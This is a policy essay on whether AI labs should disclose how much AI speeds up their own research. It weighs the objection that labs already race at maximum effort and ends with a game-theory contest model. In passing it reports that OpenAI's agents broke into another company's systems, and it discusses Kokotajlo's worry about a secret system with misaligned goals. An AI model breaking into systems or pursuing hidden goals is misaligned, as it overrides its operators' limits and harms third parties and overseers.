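# The objection that frontier AI developers already race at maximum effort

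## What would be disclosed, and what racing harder means

The companies that build the most capable AI systems now use them to help build the next ones. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether these companies should publish how much this speeds up their research. Opponents fear that rivals who learn of the speedup will race harder. The objection to this argument is that frontier developers already go as fast as their computing power and staff allow, so the news would change little. Critics of the objection answer that the news may prompt others who are not yet racing, such as governments, investors and smaller AI companies, to start.

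The frontier is the level of the most capable current models, and the leading developers are the few companies whose models set it, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Second-tier firms build large models behind the frontier, or could begin to. Research speedup is how much faster AI research goes because AI systems do part of it. A company that achieves in one year what would have taken two years without AI has a research speedup of two. Disclosure means that a developer tells outsiders about its research speedup or internal capabilities, either publicly or to a few people in confidence.

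### How AI speeds up AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into stages: coming up with ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI systems have made their clearest gains in designing experiments, because much of that work is writing and debugging code. They can also draw charts and find patterns across many runs. They may help monitor long training runs for signs of failure, though data on how well they do this is scarce. There is even less evidence on how well they choose ideas. The paper cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, and in some cases beat human experts.

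Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test that the company repeats with every new version of Claude, its family of AI models. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much the starting code can be improved and should not be read as a speedup of real training.

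A less tightly specified case comes from AI safety research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) an open question, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it, in 800 hours of combined running time and for about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-size models.

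The work left to humans is mostly choosing what to work on and which results to trust. If AI systems took over those choices too, the result would be full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with less and less human work. Anthropic wrote in June that it had not reached that point and that it might never come.

When AI speeds up only some research tasks, research as a whole speeds up by less, because the remaining tasks limit the overall pace. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If 80% of the work goes ten times faster, the whole goes about 3.6 times faster, and even if that 80% took no time at all, the whole would go only 5 times faster. Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude began to produce more code than its human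 reviewers could comfortably read.

A company whose staff work five times as fast does not progress five times as fast, and how much it does gain is disputed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that researchers must work about 5 times as fast for overall AI progress to double. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it then observed. Redwood Research takes this to mean a factor of about 40, around eight times its own guess, and considers it far too high.

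### Why the best evidence is inside the companies

Outsiders usually follow AI progress through benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a real software project and bug report and asks for a fix. In two years, models' scores on it rose from low single digits to near the maximum. Such results make a research speedup plausible but don't measure it. Chan and colleagues point out that most current benchmarks test software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as choosing among ideas. They add that nobody knows how well a high score translates into productivity when a model is used in a real team's daily work.

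A developer has records of who or what wrote each piece of code, how often an engineer had to step in, and where the computing power went. It also has models that nobody outside the company can test. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them to the public. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that in late 2026, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still maintain that progress had kept its old pace apart from one jump, but that the scores of the company's unreleased models rule this out.

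Evidence from inside a company also has faults, especially when it comes from asking employees. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI research. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative, and it recommended a larger sample and finer-grained answer options. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

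### Four things a developer can disclose

Arguments about disclosure often treat it as one act, but a developer can reveal very different things.

- **Headline figures** are summary numbers, such as the share of a company's code that AI writes or an estimate of its research speedup. They tell a rival that something works and roughly how well.
- **Internal capability results** are the test scores of particular models, including models the company has not released. They tell a rival what level is within reach, and how far behind it is.
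- **Research methods** are the techniques behind the numbers: how the company trains its models, how it organizes thousands of agents, which kinds of work it hands over. With these a rival can copy the gain.
- **Access to internal models** lets outsiders use or test a system that the public cannot. In a rival's hands the system could itself do research.

The audience can vary as well, and Chan and colleagues suggest that some measurements should go only to auditors or key government officials.

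A disclosure from November 2026 shows how a company may draw these lines. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see internal data and interview its staff. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic kept the right to redact anything else that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a similar reason in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that sharing exactly what drives the speedup was commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the cuts make METR's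 work harder to check. Anthropic evidently saw less danger in the headline figures and some scores of unreleased models, which were published.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Nearly all the public numbers come from the companies, and they measure different things. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines added to production code that the company's records attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have given higher figures, of 90% or more, which also include scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this number "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity and ignores quality.

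Two other figures from June relate more directly to research. In a March poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. It also selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked what Claude would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's move in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

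Anthropic followed in September with a set of measurements that it plans to publish regularly. The main one is a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. It runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", performing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads". Anthropic defines this, as quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a human supervises, corrects and approves.

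By this measure Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or above, and none had reached AL5. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, gives the starting point as 1% in March.) Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and it notes that its own models made the ratings. The 26% is a share of work, so it doesn't mean that research at Anthropic goes 26% faster, or that it would go four times faster if the share reached 100%.

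In "Research acceleration", published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the company also reported on the productivity of contributors, the pace of experiments, how researchers use coding agents, and how often agents succeed or need help on tasks of different lengths. The results on agents needing help temper the announcement, since people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks in the range of four to eight hours, as Help Net Security (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

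Until November, no outsider had checked figures like these from inside a company. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and its main result uses the company's own variant of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause this, and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

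The 1.9 figure is the nearest thing to a measured research speedup so far, but it compares Anthropic's pace with its own earlier pace, not with its pace without AI. AI was already writing some of the company's code before October 2025, which would make the full speedup from AI larger than the figure suggests. Causes other than AI may account for part of the 1.9, which would make the speedup from AI smaller.

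### Three meanings of racing harder

The worry about disclosure is that a rival would do more to catch up if it saw credible evidence that AI systems make AI research much faster. It would conclude that the company with the better models will use them to build still better ones, so a company that falls behind may stay behind. Other developers would reason the same way, and dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner, with less time for anyone to prepare. This could happen even if no developer is reckless, and the disclosure may have been meant to warn the public.

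"Does more" can also mean more effort, as when a developer that is already racing buys more chips, hires more researchers or moves computing power from its products to research. The objection applies to this sense, because a developer can increase its effort only if it has been holding something back. A company that wants twice as many chips but cannot buy them faces a binding constraint, and it cannot get more just because new evidence shows that they are valuable.

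A developer can also go faster by cutting back on the testing, security, safety research and delays that slow it down, even when it has reached the limit of its compute and talent. Anthropic, for instance, reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work, and it could use that share for other work the next day. Shortening delays offers even more room to speed up. OpenAI held back some of its training in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into another company's systems, and a frightened competitor might decide to wait less.

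Another possibility is mobilization, in which an actor that was not racing starts to race or to help those who do. A government might start a national programme, an investor might fund a new laboratory, or a second-tier firm might switch from selling applications to automating its own research. Mobilization does not depend on how hard OpenAI or Anthropic already work. These actors have unused money, and some have unused chips or the power to direct other people's.

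The effect of disclosure on the race depends on what is disclosed. A headline figure can give a rival a reason to hurry, but it won't speed up a rival that is already working as hard as it can. A research method could speed up even that rival, because it lets a company get more out of the same chips and staff. The claim of maximum effort, even if it is entirely true, therefore does not show that publishing methods is harmless. It can at most show that publishing headline figures is harmless, and only if "racing harder" means more effort by the companies already in front. People who take it to mean fewer precautions or new entrants can accept the claim in full and still oppose publication.

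## The two positions in their holders' own terms

Daniel Kokotajlo stated the objection in one paragraph of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the group, which forecasts how AI will develop. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Most of the essay concerns the danger that a company trains such a system and tells almost nobody. He raises the objection while explaining why he stopped thinking that openness would be worse.

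### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Kokotajlo guessed that the public usually hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen that delay while they used the system to automate their own research, because they would fear a public backlash, a government shutdown of the project, and competitors racing harder to catch up. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was safe, and a handful of executives and White House officials would make the decisions. He thought the most likely outcome was that this small group would wrongly trust a system whose goals differed from the intended ones. If the system turned out as intended, the same few people would hold unprecedented power.

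He used to think that openness would set off an intense race, and that the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI to seize power from others. By 2025 he thought that "to a significant extent this race is happening anyway". He had also expected announcements of AGI milestones to make rivals speed up, but he now expected rivals to be "racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless".

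Kokotajlo hedges his wording and adds that he is not confident in any of it. He also accepts that openness has costs, including that bad actors would learn some things sooner. His case for openness therefore allows for some extra racing, as long as it does less harm than secrecy would. He thinks that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the systems for hidden faults, and that a small group would find it harder to take power if everyone else knew what was happening.

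Insiders have since described the race much as he did. About 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. The 2026 essay *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* quotes the letter's description of "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". These statements are good evidence that a race exists, but much weaker evidence that nobody in it could go faster.

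Kokotajlo wants each company to publish its best internal results on every capability measure of interest once its models reach certain benchmark scores. The company would then also let at least ten thousand outside researchers use the models it runs internally, under heavy monitoring. It would publish a safety case, a written argument that a system does not endanger the public, and let employees criticize it openly. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would stay secret. The AI Futures Project's later *AI 2040 transparency plan* makes openness part of a slowdown that the United States and China could each verify.

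Kokotajlo wants a slowdown in which countries proceed cautiously together, and he thinks secrecy is an obstacle. Whether transparency would help may depend on how much rivals trust each other. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) reports a game-theory result about companies that decide when to stop racing and can observe, after a delay, whether a rival has stopped. With low trust, they always race to disaster. With intermediate trust, shortening the delay can at first make matters worse, because each company prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. The result concerns learning that a rival has stopped, so it is more relevant to Kokotajlo's remedy than to his claim about effort.

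### The Manhattan Project

Kokotajlo supports his claim about rivals by comparing an AGI project to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared that Congress would cut off the money, but Kokotajlo says Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese Communist Party to find out about an AGI project in the same way, whether or not the American public hears of it. Publishing a safety case and internal capabilities would then mostly give China information that it already had from spying and hacking, or that would not help it go faster. He suspects that company leaders and the White House will exaggerate how much publishing this would help China.

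At least some people in the industry seem to share his assumption about spying. In his podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, the host Luisa Rodriguez said she found it compelling if staff at AI companies believe that China has already infiltrated them. This is a secondhand report of their belief, and it doesn't show what the spies have learned.

Commenters on the forum copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* make two useful criticisms of the comparison. One says that some scientists and engineers leaked the secrets to Moscow because they did not want any single country to be able to dictate to the rest. Spying for a rival power served that purpose in a way that telling Congress would not have. On this account, the leak depended on what particular people wanted, and staff at an American AI company may feel no such duty towards China. Another commenter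 doubts that American companies spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. If so, the comparison applies to a foreign state with a large intelligence service, but it reveals little about what OpenAI knows about Anthropic, or what a second-tier firm knows about either.

The Soviet atomic programme presents a further difficulty. Soviet leaders had good intelligence on the American bomb during the war, but their own programme stayed small until August 1945, when Stalin turned it into a crash programme after the United States bombed Hiroshima. A rival can evidently learn about a technology through its spies and still hold back until a public demonstration shows that it works. The history therefore supports the claim that a determined rival finds out, but it is evidence against the claim that a rival who has found out must already be working at maximum effort.

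Kokotajlo compares the AI race to the Manhattan Project to show that secrecy fails. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, made the same comparison but warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

### Where the argument from compute and talent comes from

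Kokotajlo does not explain what stops rivals from racing harder, and his essay does not mention the familiar explanation that chips and skilled researchers are scarce. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, posted two years earlier by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2023), comes closest to that explanation. Christiano wrote that many people were already trying to scale up AI as quickly as they could. They were "already pushing hard enough to start running into significantly diminishing returns" because compute, investment and the training of new scientists could not keep up. He argued that getting still more people excited would therefore have a less than proportional effect.

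Diminishing returns are weaker than a binding constraint. A company that faces them still gains something from each additional billion it spends, but less than from the last. Christiano's reason therefore supports only the claim that disclosure changes little about effort, not that it changes nothing.

A stricter version of the objection appears in a forum argument about how far AI could speed up research. One participant expected that AI companies have no spare compute, because small experiments already use it around the clock. As evidence, they cited the trouble that OpenAI's Superalignment team, a safety group, had getting compute. But this example fits the objection poorly, because it suggests that a company short of compute can still find some by taking it from safety work.

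The usual form of the objection, with compute and talent as the limits, is therefore a reconstruction. It combines Kokotajlo's conclusion with a stronger version of Christiano's reason. This is fair, since Kokotajlo's claim needs a reason like this, but neither of them argued for the full objection.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI strategy, made an argument close to the objection when discussing product releases, in a forum exchange about his 2023 proposals for reducing AI risk. His opponent held that releasing a major product some months early brings transformative AI forward by at least as many months, because the release attracts money and talent and raises demand for chips. Karnofsky disagreed. He argued that if OpenAI had delayed ChatGPT by a few months and still released GPT-4 when it did, research would have continued in the meantime, and the companies already active had enough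 money to work at roughly maximum speed. He had worried more about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022. Once ChatGPT was out, further acceleration seemed to him to matter much less, and he thought the harm had kept shrinking since, though he remained ambivalent.

Karnofsky used an earlier form of this reasoning to discuss product releases and whether a careful company should work at the frontier. He did not discuss publishing research speedups. His remark about maximum speed applied to the companies already in front and to a period of a few months.

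Karnofsky also left open how investment responds to news. ChatGPT may have raised excitement as far as it could go, so that only time limited how fast money and people arrived, or investment may follow the level of capability that people can see. He guessed that the truth lay somewhere in between. To the extent that investment follows visible capability, a company that publishes the scores of its unreleased models will draw more money into the field, which weakens the objection.

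### The reply in the comments

The fullest reply to Kokotajlo also comes from the forum comments. A commenter expected Kokotajlo's measures to speed up other developers a great deal, including American competitors and the makers of open-source models, and named three ways this would happen.

One is that disclosure points rivals towards the right research direction. A developer that doesn't know which of several approaches will work has to spread its researchers and compute among them. When a competitor's results show that one approach works, the developer can drop the others. Like a published method, this hint helps even a company already at full effort. How much a rival learns depends on how detailed the disclosure is. A bare score may be enough if there is one obvious way to reach it, but it doesn't reveal a clever trick, which stays hidden until somebody rediscovers it.

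Disclosure also helps motivate and secure very large investments. A founder who asks for billions can point to a competitor's published results as proof that the money will buy something. This challenges the objection's premise, because money partly limits effort. A company that is spending everything it has today may spend twice as much next year, once such results have persuaded its backers.

Finally, a developer could use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of another. This requires access to the stronger model, so the danger comes from Kokotajlo's proposal to let ten thousand outside researchers use internal models, not from publishing a figure. Monitoring might catch someone who collected outputs on a large scale, and another commenter thought so few users could take only a limited amount.

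Writers who favour transparency, or who worry about secrecy, have conceded parts of this reply. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* asks why a company might hide an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. One reason it gives is that a company that reveals it has reached that point may push others to increase their efforts. The essay also notes that AI companies must keep raising capital, which is much easier in public. Its main guess is that an intelligence explosion would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, within a range of $70 million to $2 trillion. A company that publishes its research speedup may therefore increase its own effort as well as its rivals'.

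*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes that a company which uses a model internally must also offer it to researchers at other companies. A better research tool would then no longer give its maker an advantage, so companies would have less reason to automate AI research. But the essay acknowledges that the rule would probably speed up overall progress in the short term, since firms that had fallen behind could rejoin the race. It also notes that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models in August 2025 because OpenAI staff were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic acted as if a leading competitor still had something to gain.

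A second commenter replied that these were good reasons for a company not to disclose on its own, but thought a rule for every company was the more important case. The main question there is whether American companies spend more on safety when their competitors are further behind. If they don't, helping those competitors catch up reduces safety less than critics fear. Any loss of safety has to be weighed against the good the information does elsewhere, for instance by bringing in groups outside the AI companies.

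The same commenter came closest to Kokotajlo's own position in arguing that people in the industry and investors probably already know more or less what is happening. The wider public does not respond, the commenter added, because without more credible sources anyone can dismiss the claims as hype. On this view, disclosure would tell those who might race little they don't already know, but it would inform those who might restrain them. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives some support to the point about hype. It describes a scenario in which an employee announces online that an intelligence explosion has begun, and it predicts that the public would dismiss a claim that the company's AI massively speeds up research but would be more likely to take seriously a claim that the AI had harmed someone.

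The answer about hype is the strongest in the thread, but it divides outsiders too neatly. Investors who have funded OpenAI for years are better informed than a pension fund that has stayed away. A government that took the claims for marketing might regulate once it believed them, or start its own programme. Credible disclosure could therefore lead some sceptics to join the race as well as lead others to slow it.

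The first commenter replied that more sharing between American companies might speed up the whole field. It might also slow the field, since a research secret is worth less when its owner has to share it, though the commenter put little trust in this kind of reasoning. Ideally, information would flow from the most reckless companies to the more careful ones. A transparency rule might do the opposite, because the companies that guard their information well may also spend more on safety, and they would have the most to disclose. The commenter put the chance that public pressure would reduce safety spending at between 2% and 20%, and accepted that more transparency would probably raise it. By the end, the two disagreed mainly about the size of the speedup, which neither had measured.

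### Christiano's defence of sharing

Christiano favours disclosure without relying on the claim that developers already race at maximum effort. He wrote his 2023 post at the request of ARC Evals, the evaluation team that later became METR. He wanted ARC Evals to share test tasks, results, descriptions of what AI agents can and cannot do, and even details of agent design that might slightly improve on the state of the art. He granted that this might increase investment in AI but argued that the benefits were larger.

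Christiano thought the benefits would come from better precautions and better policy. A developer that underestimates its own model will protect it too weakly. He also expected dangerous capabilities to be a major driver of government action, and thought clear information about them would influence policy more than it influenced investment. He believed realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. As a "wild guess", he put the benefits of sharing at 5 to 10 times the harm from the acceleration.

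Christiano thought the harm from speeding up AI was small partly because early investment uses up easy gains. If people learn today that agents work better than they had thought and invest in them, progress speeds up now but slows later, because they have already made improvements that others would have made then. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, and he found anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He also guessed that an extra day of preparation is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers can then study the real dangers.

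If *d* is the number of days given back and *v* is the value of a later day compared with a day now, the net effect of speeding up by one day is *dv* − 1. With Christiano's central guesses, this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the acceleration does no net harm. At the top of his range for *d*, it is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, a clear gain. At the bottom, *d* is 0 and the whole day is lost. Christiano thought that a later day might often be worth much more than two days now, in which case speeding up would be a net gain even if only half a day were given back.

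The result depends heavily on what the new money buys. Christiano pointed out that *d* must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by one day brings the future one day closer. He put *d* above zero for software and well below zero for more and better compute. If disclosure leads investors to pay for more chip production, a one-day speedup there would therefore bring the future more than one day closer. His favourable figure for agents also assumed that they were neglected, with millions of dollars going into them while billions went into larger models. That assumption no longer fits companies whose agents do a large part of their research. He also noted that others believe early momentum speeds up later progress, and he left that question partly open.

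His other reasons have held up better. People who build language models already have a good feel for what the models can do, so published evaluations mainly inform people outside the field. He wrote that "the people most responsible for pushing progress faster" seem the least sensitive to such information. He also doubted that most innovations depend on a single disclosure. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release.

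Christiano and the critics of the objection thus agree that outsiders learn the most from disclosure. Christiano finds this reassuring because he expects outsiders to respond largely through policy, while the critics are alarmed because some of them might join the race.

The main disagreement in the comments on Christiano's post was over his argument that better language model agents might improve safety because they break tasks into steps that people can read and check. A commenter replied that developers would find it faster to train agents end to end, rewarding them for success on long and complicated tasks, and that the result would be hard to audit. If so, information that helps people build agents is more dangerous than Christiano thought. The commenter still considered it good on balance to share information about capabilities. Christiano answered that readers could support sharing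 for either of two independent reasons: they might think understanding is valuable in general, or they might think some kinds of agents are relatively safe. The dispute over agents does not affect the first reason.

Two smaller exchanges there concern how to disclose. One participant thought the first question is what people would have done anyway, because testing a dangerous design does little harm if others are about to build it, and much more if the test gives them the idea. Another worried that companies would compete for the best score on ARC's dangerous-capability tests, and suggested publishing only the highest result on each task, without naming the model that achieved it. The reply was that the team had published only how many agents completed each task, which also makes it harder to compare models. Publishing results this way warns the public about what AI can do while giving a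 company less reason to chase a named competitor.

### What the objection has to assume

Kokotajlo and Christiano can both accept some extra racing because each weighs it against the benefits of openness. The objection is a stronger claim, that disclosure changes little about the race, and it depends on four premises.

- The leading developers cannot do more. Kokotajlo comes close to asserting this, and Christiano gives a weaker reason for it. It fails if a company still has compute, staff or money that it could move into advancing capabilities, or if the disclosure brings it new funds.
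- They already know. A competitor with a similar research speedup of its own learns little from a headline figure. Kokotajlo argues that China will find out anyway, and the second commenter beneath his post thinks the same of industry insiders and investors.
- Precautions would not fall. Kokotajlo does not defend this separately, although his earlier worry was precisely that a race rewards those who cut corners.
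- No one else who matters would join. Kokotajlo's point about Chinese spying covers one government. It does not cover investors or second-tier firms, and Christiano grants that investment may rise.

The objection can survive without some of these premises. If the leading developers already know what they would learn from a headline figure, it gives them no new reason to increase their effort or cut their precautions, and whether they have reached their limits hardly matters. If they don't know, the objection holds only if they are at their limits and keep their precautions in place. In both cases, newcomers must also stay out, because what OpenAI knows about Anthropic doesn't affect what a finance ministry or a cautious investor believes. Newcomers can also make the other premises false, for example when a newly convinced investor gives a leading developer money for chips it couldn't afford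 before.

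## A small model of when a constraint makes disclosure irrelevant

Economists model races like this one as contests, in which players spend resources to win a prize and the losers do not get their spending back. A contest between two AI companies is enough to show when a limit on effort makes disclosure irrelevant. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real companies.

### Two labs at their limit

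Two labs choose how much effort to put into advancing capabilities, *x* for the first and *y* for the second. Each unit of effort costs 1. A lab's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so the first lab earns on average

*V* · *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

where *V* is the prize as the labs perceive it. A credible report that AI greatly speeds up AI research raises *V* if the labs conclude that the winner will pull further ahead.

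One more unit of effort earns the first lab *V* · *y*/(*x* + *y*)², and the lab keeps adding units until this gain falls to the cost of 1. If the labs are identical, both stop at *V*/4, so with *V* = 100 each wants 25 units. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) uses the same formula for earnings and finds that each of *n* identical players spends (*n* − 1)/*n*² of the prize, which is also a quarter for two players.

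Now suppose each lab has capacity for only 15 units. Both use all of it. Disclosure then raises *V* to 150, and each lab wants to do 37.5 units but can still do only 15. Total effort is 30 before and after disclosure, so the objection is valid in this case.

The result holds because the limit was already binding before the news. A limit of 15 binds only if *V* is at least 60. If the labs had valued the prize at 40, each would have used 10 units, and the same news would have pushed both up to 15. Labs that are close to their limit but not at it can still respond.

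*A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort* (Klunover and Morgan, 2018) supports this use of a cap. It shows that when two identical players can choose only certain levels of effort, they end up near the levels they would have chosen freely. This can fail when the players value the prize differently, but that difference doesn't matter in the example. A lab facing a rival at 15 units wants 23.7 units if it values the prize at 100 and 32.4 if it values it at 150, both above the limit.

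### Buying more capacity

The limit benefits both labs. When *V* is 100, each earns 35 with the limit, while without it each would spend 25 to win the same half of the prize and earn only 25. But each lab would gain by lifting its own limit. One more unit would bring it *V* · *y*/(*x* + *y*)² − 1 after running costs, which is 0.67 when *V* is 100 and 1.5 when *V* is 150. Disclosure, by raising *V* from 100 to 150, more than doubles what a lab would pay to be allowed one more unit.

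Whether effort rises depends on what extra capacity costs. Suppose each lab can buy units beyond its first 15 at a total cost of 2 each. At *V* = 100 neither lab buys any, because an extra unit brings in only 1.67. At *V* = 150 both expand to 18.75 units, and total effort rises from 30 to 37.5. Each still wins half the time, and each earns 52.5 instead of the 60 it would have earned if neither had expanded. A limit that money can lift therefore delays the response to disclosure only until the data centre is built or the staff are trained.

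### A third firm

A second-tier firm also has capacity for 15 units, but it must spend 25 before it can compete. At *V* = 100 it would win a third of the time and earn 18.3 before that entry cost, so it stays out. At *V* = 150 it would earn 35, so it enters. The two original labs race at maximum effort in both cases, but the new entrant raises total effort by half, from 30 to 45.

A third firm enters once *V* passes 120. News that raises the prize to 115 would change nothing, while news that raises it just past 120 would add 15 units at once. Each original lab would then earn 35, as it did before the news, so it would gain nothing from the larger prize. A lab that foresees this has a commercial reason to keep quiet, whatever it thinks about safety.

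The newcomer raises total effort because it brings capacity that the others could not have used. Suppose instead that every firm has to buy from a fixed world supply of 30 units and has no separate limit of its own. With two labs bidding, the price settles where they want 30 units in total, which is 1.67 per unit at *V* = 100 and 2.5 at *V* = 150. If the third firm joined at *V* = 150, the price would have to rise to about 3.33 to keep total demand at 30 units. The newcomer would pay 33.3 for 10 units, win a third of the prize and gain 16.7. That is less than its entry cost of 25, so it stays out. The increase in *V* therefore raises only the price of capacity, and the extra money goes to the suppliers.

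A prize above 225 would bring the third firm in even then, but the three would share the same 30 units. This version of the constraint supports the objection best, because with world supply fixed, neither richer labs nor new entrants can raise total effort. But the constraint also has to last, and suppliers who earn 50% more per unit have a reason to produce more. An actor that already owns idle chips can also use them without outbidding anyone.

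### Moving capacity out of precautions

So far in the model, the labs have used all their capacity to go faster. Now each lab can split its 15 units, which it has already paid for, between speed *s* and precautions. It values the precautions at 25 · ln(16 − *s*), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each additional unit of precautions adds less value than the one before.

Each lab moves units from precautions into speed until one more unit of either is worth the same. For two equal labs this means *V*/(4*s*) = 25/(16 − *s*), or *s* = 16*V*/(*V* + 100). At *V* = 100 speed is 8 and precautions are 7. At *V* = 150 speed rises to 9.6 and precautions fall to 5.4. Each lab uses 15 units in both cases, so an observer who counted only chips and staff would see no change.

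After this shift, each lab still wins half the time but is 5.6 worse off than if both had kept the old split. A rule that held precautions at 7 would leave both better off by their own standards, and under it disclosure would change nothing. The formula also assumes that the value of precautions doesn't depend on the prize. If an accident would make a lab lose the prize, a bigger prize would make precautions more valuable too, and the shift would be smaller.

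### News that lowers effort

Labs at their limit can't increase effort when *V* rises, but disclosure can also reduce *V*, which can lower their effort. For example, an independent assessment might find that a company's research speedup is much smaller than its rivals had assumed. If *V* falls to 50, each of the two original labs wants only 12.5 units, and total effort drops from 30 to 25.

This matters for a rule that requires disclosure before anyone knows what the figures will show. Suppose *V* is equally likely to be 150 or 50. Without disclosure, the labs act on the average of 100 and use 15 units each. With disclosure, they use 15 or 12.5, an average of 13.75. If there were no limit, they would use 37.5 or 12.5 with disclosure, an average of 25, which is also what they would use without disclosure.

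Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2016), in *The value of public information in common-value Tullock contests*, prove the general result behind this for identical players who all receive the same information about the prize. If each unit of effort costs the same, better information leaves average effort unchanged. If cost grows with the square of effort, better information lowers average effort, because good news raises effort by less than equally large bad news lowers it. A hard limit on effort lies outside their assumptions, but it also makes effort respond less to good news than to bad.

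Entry has the opposite effect. If the third firm brings its own 15 units, it joins when *V* is 150 and stays away when *V* is 50. Total effort is then 45 or 25, an average of 35, compared with 30 without disclosure. Because of the limit on the leading labs, disclosure slightly lowers their average effort, but in this example a single possible entrant more than offsets that reduction.

A laggard may also reduce its effort when it learns how far behind it is. Suppose two labs think they are equal until a published test shows that one gets five times as much out of each unit of effort. At *V* = 100, the laggard's chance of winning falls to one in six, and it now wants to put in only 13.9 units. The leader also drops to 13.9, because a weaker rival is less of a threat. But if the same test raises *V* to 150, each wants to put in 20.8 units, so both go back to the limit of 15. A headline figure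 for research speedup plausibly shows both that the prize is large and that someone else is closer to it.

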